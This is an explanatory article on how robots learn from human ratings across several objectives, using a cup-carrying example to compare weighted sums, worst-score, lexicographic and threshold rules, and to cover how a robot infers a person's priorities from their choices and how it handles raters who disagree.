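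| Task | Imitation | Imitation with successes | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | Freeform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set table | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube in bowl | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average success | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Freeform Preference Learning's reported average is 75%, which is 38 percentage points above the 37% of the best baseline, a method that learned from demonstrations and successes. Part of this gain comes from the cube task, which tests whether a user can redirect the robot to a different bowl. A single overall score is poorly suited to expressing that choice. Without the cube task, Freeform Preference Learning averages 73% and the best baseline 40%, which is still a gain of 33 points.

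The evidence for judging each objective separately is stronger than the evidence for letting annotators name the objectives. The researchers set the objectives in advance for three of the four real tasks, and only the annotators on the toast task wrote their own. The large gain on toast is encouraging, but no experiment compared annotators' own objectives with a fixed list on the same task.

Separate judgements also helped less in a simulation where the robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order. Freeform Preference Learning reached 84% success and the baseline using overall choices reached 79%, a difference well within the error margins. Collecting separate judgements was not enough on its own to produce a good policy. Another baseline used them but averaged the rewards across the axes before training the policy, and it reached only 18%, though its different training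 method may also have contributed.

Much of the method would carry over to ratings. A designer could keep the reward model that takes the axis as text and replace the Bradley–Terry formula with the ordinal model, using separate thresholds for each objective. Ratings would also give the absolute level on each axis, which comparisons don't. Torne and colleagues drop pairs that the annotator marks as equivalent, whereas an ordinal model would treat two ratings of 4 as evidence that the motions are close. They didn't test ratings, so the size of the gain might differ with ratings.

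### More work for the rater

Separate judgements take longer per motion but less time per answer, because the person watches the video only once for all the answers. Torne and colleagues found that an overall choice took people about 1.85 times as long as each separate answer. With five answers per pair, as in the toast task, separate judgements would take about 2.7 times as long as an overall choice.

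Separate judgements can be worth the extra time. For the shorts, which had ten axes, collecting as many overall choices as separate ones would have been impractical. The researchers still spent more annotation time on the overall choices, but the resulting policy succeeded in 30% of trials, compared with 55% for the policy based on separate choices.

### When one quality colours the others

Asking all the questions at once saves time but makes a halo effect more likely, in which a person's impression of one quality, or of the whole, affects their other scores. Someone relieved that motion A spilled nothing might give it a 3 for quickness when its measured time would merit a 1. The scores would then understate the conflict between quickness and care.

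Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured the effect with written texts. Online workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. They rated either one criterion per task or all five together. Rating all five together reduced the variance of a worker's scores across the criteria from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles, but barely changed the average scores.

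The researchers released the single-criterion tasks on different days, which may explain some of that reduction. A worker whose standards vary from day to day will give more varied scores even without a halo effect. Separating the questions also doubled the pay, from $0.05 for one task with all five criteria to $0.10 in total for five single-criterion tasks.

Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the effect statistically. Their model treats each rating as the sum of a general impression that varies by worker and text, a part specific to the criterion, an adjustment for how generously people score that criterion, and noise. They checked its estimates against the average of 100 single-criterion ratings. With ten workers per review, adding the impression term raised the correlation for a text's general quality from 0.31 to 0.60. The results were less consistent for individual criteria, which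 matter more for a robot that needs separate scores for quickness and care. With five workers, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.35 for coherence but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 for writing style.

Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, found a similar pattern when people judged robots. In five experiments, people watched videos of two robots without humanlike bodies. One robot showed a cue, such as learning from past experience or reaching its goal by different means, and the other did not. Each cue raised people's ratings of most of the other mental qualities. Some of this may be reasonable inference, since a robot that learns probably also adapts to its surroundings. The same could happen with the cup if a smooth start led people to expect, and then report, a careful finish.

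Ratings of different qualities sometimes overlap because people don't perceive the qualities separately. *Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) reports an experiment in which people rated the saturation and brightness of single-colour images. They perceived changes in saturation as changes in brightness, so their two ratings were correlated. Modelling the ratings jointly helped recover the true values. Similarly, a fast robot motion might look rougher than it is, even to someone trying hard to judge speed and care separately.

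### Qualities missing from the list

A form with scales for quickness and care has no place for a complaint that the arm passed too close to someone's face. The person may leave the complaint out or lower the score for care, and the robot may then infer that the cup was unsteady. Free-text axes reduce this problem because annotators can add a quality when they notice it, but Torne and colleagues' policy still works from a fixed set of axes chosen before training.

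People may also never see a motion that does badly on a particular quality. If every motion they see keeps the cup level, for example, they have no reason to mention spilling. Merker and colleagues asked about simulated motions because a real arm would need a safety filter, which would leave only acceptable behaviour to judge. Reward models trained on such data tend to give too high a score to behaviour that people would reject.

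Merker and colleagues' robot used comparisons to ask about objectives that a person's demonstrations had neglected. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead names the uncertain feature in words and asks the person for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a small user study with a physical robot, this produced rewards closer to what people wanted than other forms of feedback did. The paper suggests that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, which would also be an easy way to decide whether a rating form needs another scale.

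### Thickness and overall quality in peeling

Some objectives need little human judgement. For example, a clock can time the cup's journey, so the person only has to rate care. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel apples and potatoes by combining a score for the thickness of the peel with a broader human judgement. The paper calls the thickness score quantitative, but an expert assigned it by eye, sorting short segments of each peel into six categories such as "nominal" and "excessive". For the broader judgement, the same expert gave each whole peel a score from 0 to 9.

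Lookup tables convert both judgements to rewards between 0 and 1, which the method combines as follows:

r = R_thickness, if R_thickness < 0.1
r = αR_thickness + (1 − α)R_overall, otherwise

The weight α on the thickness score is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. An apple segment that is slightly too thick gets 0.8 for thickness. If the whole peel scores 8, which converts to 0.9, the combined reward is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.815. An excessively thick segment gets 0 however good the rest of the peel is. The two judgements overlap because the overall score partly depends on thickness. For example, a long, thick peel gets a 7 and a medium-length, thin one gets an 8.

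The arm first learned to peel by imitating demonstrations. Fine-tuning then trained it to correct its actions towards the demonstrated ones, giving more weight to moments with a higher reward. The researchers tested each version in five trials per food and counted a score above 3 as a success.

| Training | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
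| Fine-tuned on thickness | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on overall score | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

With five trials, most of the differences in success are uncertain, although the gap between 0% and 100% on apples is clear. The expert judged thickness twice per second of peeling but gave the overall score only once per peel, so part of the benefit of combining the two rewards may come from more frequent feedback. In a separate test, the researchers gave a detailed reward only once per trajectory, and success fell to 40% on apples and 0% on potatoes.

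## What it means for one objective to have priority

A person who tells a robot that care matters more than quickness could mean several things. Care might have a larger weight in an average. It might come strictly first, so that no gain in quickness makes up for any loss of care. It might only have to reach a minimum. Or it might come first at certain moments, such as when the robot sets the cup down beside a guest. These readings can lead to different choices among the four cup motions. Motion A scored 1 for quickness and 5 for care, B scored 2 and 3, C scored 5 and 1, and D scored 1 and 3. Putting care strictly first picks A, while requiring at least 3 for care and then taking the quickest motion picks B.

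### Weighted averages

Linear scalarisation multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results. For scores x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that are at least 0 and add up to 1, the overall score is

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), a robot searching a house for an object has a weight for each of five objectives, including safety and time, and changing the weights changes how it searches.

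If quickness has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the motions on the Pareto front score

A: 5 − 4w
B: 3 − w
C: 1 + 4w

A beats B whenever w is below 2/3, and C beats B whenever w is above 2/5. Every possible weight meets at least one of these conditions, so B never wins. A wins when w is below 1/2, and C wins when it is above. If an owner moves the weight from 0.49 to 0.51, the robot switches directly from the most careful motion to the most careless one.

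B loses because the average of A and C beats it. A robot that chose between them by coin toss would average 3 for quickness and 3 for care, while B scores 2 and 3. No weighted sum can put B above that average, and at least one of A and C always scores at least as well as the average. The owner may still prefer B, since the coin toss would deliver half of the cups with a 1 for care. If B had scored 3 and 4, which beats the coin toss, it would have won for every weight between 1/3 and 3/5.

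### Why a weight depends on the scale

A weight can be interpreted only once the rating scales are fixed. With w = 0.4, A scores 3.4 and C scores 2.6, so A is chosen. Suppose the person had rated quickness on a scale of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which doubles every quickness score. With the same weight, A would score 3.8 and C would score 4.6, so the fast motion would be chosen instead. The designer could restore the original choice by halving the weight on quickness and leaving the weight on care unchanged.

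The spread of the scores also affects which objective has priority. If every motion scored 4 or 5 for care while quickness ranged from 1 to 5, quickness would determine most choices between motions, even with equal weights. Designers therefore often rescale each objective to a common range, but the original range depends on which motions the robot has tried, and one unusually fast motion can change it.

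If the steps between ratings are unequal, B might win under linear scalarisation once the ratings are replaced with the underlying values they represent, even though no weight makes it win with the original ratings. For example, if most of the improvement in care comes between 1 and 3, the designer might replace the care ratings 1, 3 and 5 with 1, 4.5 and 5. B would then become (2, 4.5) and would win for any w between 1/3 and about 0.54.

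### Judging a motion by its worst score

The designer can also select B without changing any scores, by choosing the motion whose worst score is highest. The worst score is 2 for B and 1 for each of the others.

Chebyshev scalarisation extends this idea to unequal weights. It starts from an ideal point z*, which holds the best score on each objective, here (5, 5). It then picks the motion with the smallest value of

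T(x) = maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ* − xᵢ)

Each motion is scored by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, and the motion with the smallest score wins. With equal weights, B wins because it falls at most 3 points short, while A falls 4 points short on quickness and C falls 4 points short on care. B wins when the weight on quickness is between 1/3 and 4/7. A wins below that range and C wins above it. If the ideal point lies slightly beyond the best scores, every option on a Pareto front wins for some choice of weights.

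The rule counts only the worst shortfall, so it can ignore obvious improvements. If the robot knew only A and D, they would tie under equal weights, even though A dominates D. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the ordinary sum, which breaks the tie in A's favour.

The rule is also hard to combine with reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards step by step. Suppose a motion scores (5, 1) in its first half and (1, 5) in its second. Its totals are 6 and 6, so its worst total is 6, but adding the worst score from each half gives only 2. Applying the rule at every step therefore won't necessarily maximise the worst total.

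### Strict order

In a strict (lexicographic) order, the robot compares motions on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. It picks A if care comes first and C if quickness comes first.

A weighted sum can imitate this order if the range of scores is known. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, one extra point for care has to outweigh up to four points for quickness, so care needs more than four times the weight, which means w must be below 0.2. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) describes how this can fail when the range varies. Its delivery robot should keep off lawns unless that would force it over a curb it can't climb. A long route can build up a much larger lawn penalty than a short one, so a weight that puts curbs first on a short route may not do so on a long one.

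The method applies the order directly. A trained policy proposes several paths, and the robot keeps those whose cost on the top objective is within a set tolerance of the lowest. It then filters those paths the same way on the next objective. The tolerance prevents tiny, noisy differences in the top cost from determining the choice. For the cup, a tolerance of half a point on care leaves only A. A tolerance of two points leaves A, B and D, and the robot then picks B because it is the quickest of the three, so a larger tolerance can change the choice.

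Before filtering, the method adjusts each path to reduce the lower-priority cost *f* without raising the higher-priority cost *g*. It moves the path a small distance in the direction −d, where

d = ∇f + λ∇g,  λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖², 0)

The gradients ∇f and ∇g point in the directions in which the costs *f* and *g* rise fastest, and φ is the rate at which *g* must fall. For example, if ∇f = (1, −1), ∇g = (0, 1) and φ = 0.5, reducing *f* alone would raise *g* at a rate of 1. The formula gives λ = 1.5 and d = (1, 0.5), which lowers *g* at a rate of 0.5 and still lowers *f*, though more slowly. λ is zero when reducing *f* alone already lowers *g* fast enough.

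In Jia and How's experiments, engineers coded the costs and nobody rated the paths. On a benchmark of 60 simulated door-to-door deliveries, their method followed the operator's preferences substantially better than weighted sums with tuned weights. In one delivery, the distance travelled on grass fell from 28.3 metres to zero. The advantage was smaller for robot arms, where the ranges of the costs varied less between attempts. With the arms, a well-chosen fixed weight could match the method's best performance, but the fixed weight worked over a narrower range of settings.

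### Multiplying scores to create an order

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, put an order into the reward itself. Engineers write a list of requirements and sort them into safety, target and comfort. A safety requirement scores 0 or 1, and the others score anything from 0 to 1. With one requirement of each kind, the value of the robot's current state is

Ψ = s + s·t + s·t·c

For the cup, s could be 1 while the coffee stays in and 0 once it spills, t could measure progress towards the table, and c could measure how smooth the motion is. If the robot is halfway there with a smoothness of 0.8, Ψ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the coffee spills, Ψ drops to 0. At each step the robot receives the change in Ψ, plus a basic reward for reaching the target.

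The product gives safety strict priority, but target and comfort can still compensate for each other. A robot that is 60% of the way to the table with a smoothness of 0 has a value of 1.6, which is lower than the value of the smoother robot that is halfway there.

Berducci and colleagues compared this reward with two weighted sums on eight simulated tasks. One sum used equal weights, and the other used 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. They also tested the rewards experts had written for each task. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the robot stayed safe and reached its target.

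| Task | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS | Experts' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 90% | 78% | 87% | 78% |
| Lunar lander | 91% | 91% | 91% | 72% |
| Two-legged walker | 40% | 43% | 96% | 99% |
| Walker with obstacles | 3% | 3% | 85% | 29% |
| Driving alone | 69% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Following a car | 73% | 81% | 99% | 97% |
| Four-legged robot | 73% | 7% | 90% | 96% |
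| Humanoid | 0% | 0% | 74% | 99% |

At least one weighted sum did about as well as HPRS on three tasks, but both weighted sums did worse than HPRS on the other five. Giving safety more of the weight made the four-legged robot much worse at reaching its target, although it avoided falling in 94% of episodes. It may have learned to avoid falling simply by staying put. The comparison included only two sets of weights, so better tuning might have closed some of the gaps.

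In HPRS, the robot receives the basic reward only for reaching the target, and Berducci and colleagues prove that adding the change in Ψ leaves the best policy unchanged. In theory, then, the priorities guide learning without changing its final aim. But the comfort requirements clearly affected the trained behavior. The two-legged walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time when training included them and 33% of the time when it did not. One possible reason is that the proof assumes no discounting, while the walker's training used a discount factor of 0.99. With discounting, a robot that spends longer in states where Ψ is high receives slightly more reward. Training may also have stopped before the robot found the best policy.

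### Minimum thresholds

A threshold sets a level that is good enough. A, B and D qualify if care must be at least 3, and B is the quickest of them. A threshold of 4 leaves only A, and with a threshold of 1 the quickest is C. The designer can therefore select any motion on the front by changing the threshold, without deciding how many points of quickness a point of care is worth.

Thresholds and strict priority orders depend only on how the ratings rank, so unequal steps between ratings don't affect them. But each rating must keep the same meaning throughout training. If the person's standards rise, the robot may reject behaviour that the person once accepted.

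The designer also has to say whether the threshold applies to every motion or to the average. A robot that chooses between A and C by coin toss averages 3 for care, so it meets a threshold applied to the average even though half of its motions score 1. For spills, a limit on the share of motions rated below 3 would usually be closer to what the owner wants.

If no motion meets every requirement, the designer needs a rule for which requirement to relax. For example, none of the four cup motions scores at least 4 on both objectives. Jia and How propose relaxing the lower-priority requirements first when several high-priority costs conflict, although their experiments used only two costs and never needed this rule.

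### Priorities that change during a task

The owner might want the arm to hurry across an empty kitchen and then set the cup down gently. If quickness came strictly first during the crossing and care strictly first at the table, the arm would move like C and then like A, but it might spill coffee on the way. A threshold of 3 for care during the crossing avoids this, and the arm would then move like B and finish like A. Ratings of whole motions can't show that someone wants the priorities to change partway through, so the person would have to rate each phase separately or state the priorities directly.

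*Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum* (Tao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes an early robot method with changing priorities. The researchers trained a JACO robot arm to push a cube off a table without touching the objects around it. They coded rewards of +1 or −1 for avoiding obstacles, moving the cube and saving time, and divided the task into three phases according to the arm's position.

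In each phase, the arm learned the top objective first and then added the others one at a time. Once it had learned an objective, the current episode ended if that objective's reward fell below its average over the last ten episodes. This method, called the adaptive hierarchical reward mechanism, lets the robot choose the order of the objectives in each phase. The researchers compared it with two orders chosen by engineers and with an equally weighted sum, training each version for 300 episodes and testing it 40 times.

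| Source of the priorities | Success | Obstacles touched | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, separately for each phase | 92.5% | 2 | 3.8 s |
| Engineers, separately for each phase | 85% | 5 | 4.4 s |
| Engineers, one order throughout | 75% | 36 | 6.5 s |
| Equal weights | 10% | 39 | 8.3 s |

The two versions with changing priorities touched far fewer obstacles than the others. Their numbers of successful attempts were close, at 37 and 34. The poor result for the weighted sum also comes from a single choice of weights and a short training run.

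In Tao and colleagues' method, "priority" means the order in which a robot learns objectives, which can differ from how much people value them. The robot gave the highest priority to the objective with the largest average reward, whether positive or negative, on the assumption that a larger reward carries more information. In the first phase it ranked avoiding obstacles highest, but only because no obstacle was within reach, so it always collected the full reward. Tao and colleagues suggest that the engineers' order matched what people expect of the robot, while the robot's own order was better for learning.

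*Multi-objective deep deterministic policy gradient for cobot trajectory planning* (Omarov, 2026) uses weights that change between four phases of spot welding on car bodies. Engineers coded the rewards and rescaled each to the range −1 to 0.

| Weight on | Approach | Alignment | Welding | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Smoothness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
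| Safety | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Force | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The weight on force rises sixfold when welding begins, because the gun has to press on the metal with a steady force. The weights do not always match the paper's description. For instance, the paper calls smoothness and productivity the main objectives during retraction, but safety has the largest single weight in that phase.

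These weights are only starting values. During training, the method increases the weight on any objective whose score *J* has fallen behind a reference score J̄, taken from the best policies found so far:

new weight ∝ max(0, β + η(J̄ − J))

Here β is the old weight and η sets the size of the change. Suppose safety is 0.2 behind its reference during the approach, the other objectives are level with theirs, and η is 0.5. The weight on safety rises from 0.25 to 0.35, then drops to 0.32 when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The final weight therefore depends on both how much the designer values safety and how badly the robot is doing at it. This may help to correct imbalanced learning, but nobody can read the designer's priorities from the final weights.

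In simulation, Omarov reports a success rate of 94.6% and collisions in 1.2% of episodes, averaged over five training runs. The figures for the strongest comparison method, a version of the soft actor-critic algorithm with memory, were 91.2% and 3.6%. There was no significance test. The new method also used a separate network to evaluate each of four groups of objectives, while the comparison methods optimised a single objective, so these results do not show how much the changing weights contributed.

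After training, the method keeps the policies that no other policy dominates and lets the operator choose among them by their weighted distance from an ideal point. For the cup motions, with equal weights and an ideal of (5, 5), the distance is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 for B and 4 for both A and C, so this rule also picks B. The operator can later change the weights and switch to another stored policy without retraining the robot.

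Priorities can also change with the situation rather than follow a fixed list of phases. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a mobile robot's policy takes in the robot's observations and the current weights for avoiding collisions, reaching the goal, and meeting the user's preferences about speed and distance from people. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), a robot likewise adjusts to new preferences without retraining, while keeping to baseline objectives such as avoiding collisions.

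### Combining a coded goal with people's judgements

Engineers can often write a reward for completing a task but not for how people want the robot to do it. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first trained a policy on a coded baseline objective. They then asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, fitted a reward model to the answers and trained policies that were Pareto optimal with respect to the baseline and the learned reward. They tested the method on social navigation, in which a robot moves among people, using comparisons from participants in a user study.

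Starting from the baseline saves people effort because they have a narrower range of behaviours to judge. If an arm had first learned to get the cup to the table, people would judge how it carries the cup and would not have to watch it miss the table. The people in this study compared whole trajectories and did not rate objectives separately.

Training on the baseline first doesn't give it strict priority. Someone still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies by deciding how much task performance to give up for behaviour people like. In a later thesis, *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues for keeping several rewards because a single one can't capture most human goals.

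### How a first priority can hide a second

A strict priority affects the data as well as the robot's choices. In *Learning from demonstration using products of experts*, Pignat, Silvério and Calinon (2020) studied a robot waiter that had to hold a tray level and bring a bottle on it to a person's hand. Keeping the tray level came first, because a tilted tray could spill the drink. When the hand was too far away, the tray in the demonstrations stayed level and stopped short of it.

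Suppose a person wants the bottle in the hand every time. It reaches the hand in two demonstrations but stops 50 cm short in a third, because the arm has limits and keeping the tray level has higher priority. A robot that studies position separately could conclude that the person wanted the bottle about 17 cm from the hand on average and didn't much mind where it went. Pignat and colleagues therefore warn against treating consistency in demonstrations as a measure of importance.

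Their remedy models the objectives together. Each objective has an "expert", a probability distribution over some property of the robot's posture, and the method multiplies the distributions:

p(q) ∝ p₁(q) × p₂(q)

Here q is the set of joint angles, and a posture is likely only if it suits both objectives. Because the distribution covers only postures the arm can take, the method can account for a target that was out of reach. A filter represents strict priority by removing any influence of the secondary objective that would disturb the primary one. If J describes how joint movements change the primary quantity and J⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse), the filter is N = I − J⁺J. Since JN = 0, small filtered movements leave the primary quantity unchanged.

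The researchers tested this on a simulated robot with two arms, each with its own target. Reaching the primary target always put the secondary one out of reach. They measured how far each learned distribution was from the true one, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Learning the two objectives separately gave an error of 1.81, multiplying them gave 0.26, and adding the priority filter gave 0.09. Without the filter, the robot also placed the primary target further away than it really was, to make up for the missing priority. In the waiter task, with ten sample postures for each of three hand positions, the robot learned the correct tray position and that keeping the tray level came first.

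These experiments used demonstrations, but ratings can also fail to reveal an objective. If the arm always carries the cup slowly because it puts care first, nearly all its motions will score 1 or 2 for quickness. The reward model will have almost no quick motions to learn from, even if the owner wants them. Rating each objective separately helps if the arm also makes some faster motions, perhaps with water in the cup, because a person can give a motion a 5 for quickness even when the water spills.

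## Learning a person's priorities, and what to do when people differ

Correct scores for the quickness and care of each motion aren't enough to predict which motion a robot's owner would choose, because the choice also depends on how much the owner values each objective. People can rate motions on each objective, but they seldom know their priorities as numerical weights. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider it often unrealistic to expect exact weights before training starts. The robot can instead infer the weights from its owner's choices.

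### What a choice between trade-offs reveals

Motion A scores 1 for quickness and 5 for care, and motion C scores 5 and 1. Someone who prefers A to C probably gives care more weight. To work out how much more, suppose the robot considers three possible weights on quickness, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and starts by treating them as equally likely. With weight w, A's overall score is 5 − 4w and C's is 1 + 4w, so A leads by 4 − 8w. The Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic model of choice, turns this lead into a probability:

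P(A preferred to C | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 8w)))

Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight's starting probability by the probability of the person's answer under that weight, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Weight on quickness | Starting probability | A's lead over C | Probability of preferring A | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
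| 0.75 | 0.33 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

One answer has lowered the expected weight on quickness from 0.5 to 0.37. The robot would have learned much less from a choice between A and D. D is as slow as A and less careful, so A scores higher under all three possible weights. After the expected answer, the probabilities of those weights would still lie between 0.29 and 0.38.

The inference depends on accurate scores. If the reward model wrongly gave A only a 3 for care, the same answer would raise the probability of the lowest weight to 0.64 instead of 0.59. The scoring error would make the robot overestimate how much the person values care.

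*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead takes the weights as given and learns a reward for each objective. A teacher compares two clips under a stated weight, and the method fits the rewards to the teacher's choices. If a teacher told to weight quickness at 0.75 still prefers A to C, the robot should probably revise its scores. But if the robot knows neither the scores nor the weights, overall comparisons can't separate them, because a change in the weights can cancel out a change in the scale of the scores. Separate ratings for each objective determine the scores, and the robot can then infer the weights from the overall comparisons.

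### Preferences that no weight describes

Some people will prefer the moderate motion B, with scores of 2 and 3, to both A and C. No weighted sum can represent this preference, because A or C always scores higher than B. If the robot starts again with three equally likely weights and is told that the person prefers B to A and B to C, their probabilities become 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22. The robot treats the answers as mostly noise and keeps choosing A or C.

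*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process over score vectors. For the cup, the input is a pair of scores such as (2, 3), and the output is the utility, meaning how much the person likes a motion with those scores. As with hidden values, the larger the difference in utility between two motions, the more predictable the person's choice. The model doesn't require a fixed formula for combining the objectives, so it can learn patterns other than a weighted sum. For example, someone might judge a motion by multiplying its two scores, which gives 5 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C.

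With only a few noisy answers, such a flexible model might also predict that the person dislikes care. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that people always prefer more of any objective, and they partly enforce this with virtual comparisons, which the person never sees. Each time the person judges a new option, the program adds two answers of its own. In one, the option beats a vector with the lowest possible score on every objective. In the other, it loses to a vector with the highest possible scores. For B, the program would add that (2, 3) beats (1, 1) and that (5, 5) beats (2, 3). These answers make the utility rise from the lowest scores to the highest, but they don't guarantee that it rises everywhere in between, so the model could still rank D above A.

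The researchers also tried starting with the assumption that the person weights all objectives equally. In simulations with five objectives, this assumption improved the model's performance during the first few questions but hurt it later. The best results came from dropping the assumption after five questions and using virtual comparisons throughout.

They then tested different ways of asking people what they prefer. In one format, people compared each new option with their current favourite. In another, they placed it in a running ranking of everything they had seen. Ranking found better options in simulation, but it had no clear advantage with 50 online workers, who spent one minute on each format choosing among job offers. Ranking was the most popular format among the workers. The researchers had told them all what to look for in a job, so this study doesn't show how well the model learns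 people's own priorities.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own priorities to choose among 75 traffic-control settings, scored on 11 objectives such as delays and queues. None of the settings dominated another. Both experts chose the same setting when they ranked the options, but different settings when they compared pairs. With only two people, this may be chance, but it suggests that an apparent difference in priorities can come from how the question is asked.

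The traffic settings had already been simulated, so their scores were available before the questions began. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, applied the approach to bandit problems, in which a learner has to try an option to find out what it yields. The learner therefore has to discover both the scores and the person's utility.

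### Asking while the robot trains

A designer could train policies for every possible priority and let the owner pick one, but most of that training would go into policies the owner doesn't want. Li and Guo's method asks questions during training and uses the answers to decide which policies to train next. Engineers code a reward for each objective, such as forward speed or energy use, so only the priorities are unknown. The method works as follows:

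1. Train a set of policies on weighted sums of the objectives, with the weights spread evenly, and keep the policies that no other policy dominates.
2. Show the person two policies and ask which is better, or whether they are equally good.
3. Refit a Gaussian process model of the person's utility to all the answers so far.
4. Rank the policies by predicted utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, and keep the top 80%.
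5. Fill the remaining 20% of the set with copies of the kept policies, give the copies new weights close to the promising ones, train the whole set again and return to step 2.

The new weights come from moving evenly spaced weights part of the way towards the nearest promising weight:

new weight = w + η(w* − w)

Here w* is the promising weight and η sets how far to move toward it. With η = 0.5 and a promising weight of 0.25 on quickness, a weight of 0.75 moves to 0.5. Li and Guo added these intermediate weights because training only on the promising ones tended to get stuck on mediocre policies. They also waited until after some training to ask the first question, because comparisons of very poor early policies were misleading.

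A new version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It compared the method with eight other algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot, seven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and the management of several small power grids. On the four-legged robot, the method found running styles, including one like a dog's, that were more natural, used less energy and matched people's preferences better than those from existing approaches.

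The utility model's only input is the coded scores, so it can single out a doglike gait only if that gait has a distinctive combination of scores. The training can also miss policies that the utility model would rate highly. If the person's favourite is like B, the Gaussian process can learn this, but training on a weighted sum of the scores won't lead the robot to B, whatever the weights. Li and Guo note that the method can use other scalarisations, and one based on each policy's worst score could reach B.

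### Whether preferences carry over

Someone who has answered many questions about how a robot should handle cups won't want to start again with plates. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera (2026) studied whether a robot arm could reuse what it had learned about a person. In their first study, 10 people chose from a limited set of motions, and the results supported the researchers' choice of objectives and their decision to offer options from the Pareto front. In the second, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore possible motions for several tasks.

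*Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the publisher ELSP, describes how a person demonstrated a task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher, and the robot adjusted its version over several interactions until it had estimated the person's preferences. The person then demonstrated another task, such as closing the dishwasher, and the robot tried to reuse the earlier estimate.

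Hertel and colleagues found that preferences differed between tasks and between people. People wanted significantly different amounts of smoothness for different tasks, but there were some common trends, including a general preference for smooth motion. People wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, so a robot that faithfully copied those demonstrations would have missed this preference.

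These results suggest that a robot should use what it learned on one task only as a tentative starting point for the next. After the single choice between A and C, the probabilities of the three weights were 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. For a new task, a designer could average each of these with one third to get 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. The robot would still favour care, but it would need fewer new answers to revise that estimate. It is still unclear how far to trust the old estimate, since the study covered only short tasks with one kind of robot.

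### When raters disagree

According to *PrefMoE*, online annotators may give conflicting answers about the same pair of robot trajectories. They may disagree about how careful a motion was or about how much care matters. With overall ratings, one annotator may also be stricter than another. Separate ratings for each objective help distinguish these cases. If two people both give A a 1 for quickness and a 5 for care but only one prefers A to C, they probably have different priorities.

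An algorithm that pools different raters' answers can assign a high probability to a priority that none of them holds. Suppose one rater prefers A to C and another prefers C to A. If the algorithm treats both answers as coming from one person, the probabilities of the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 become 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23. With ten raters on each side, the probability of 0.5 rises above 99.9%, even if every rater's true weight is 0.25 or 0.75.

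The robot then looks for the best motion under equal weights. A and C both score 3, so if the arm can also perform a motion E that scores 3.5 on each objective, the robot chooses E. Some raters may welcome this compromise, but if half refuse anything below 4 for care and the other half refuse anything below 4 for quickness, every rater rejects E. Averaging the movements themselves can be even worse. If two people steer the cup around opposite sides of a lamp, the average of their paths goes through the lamp.

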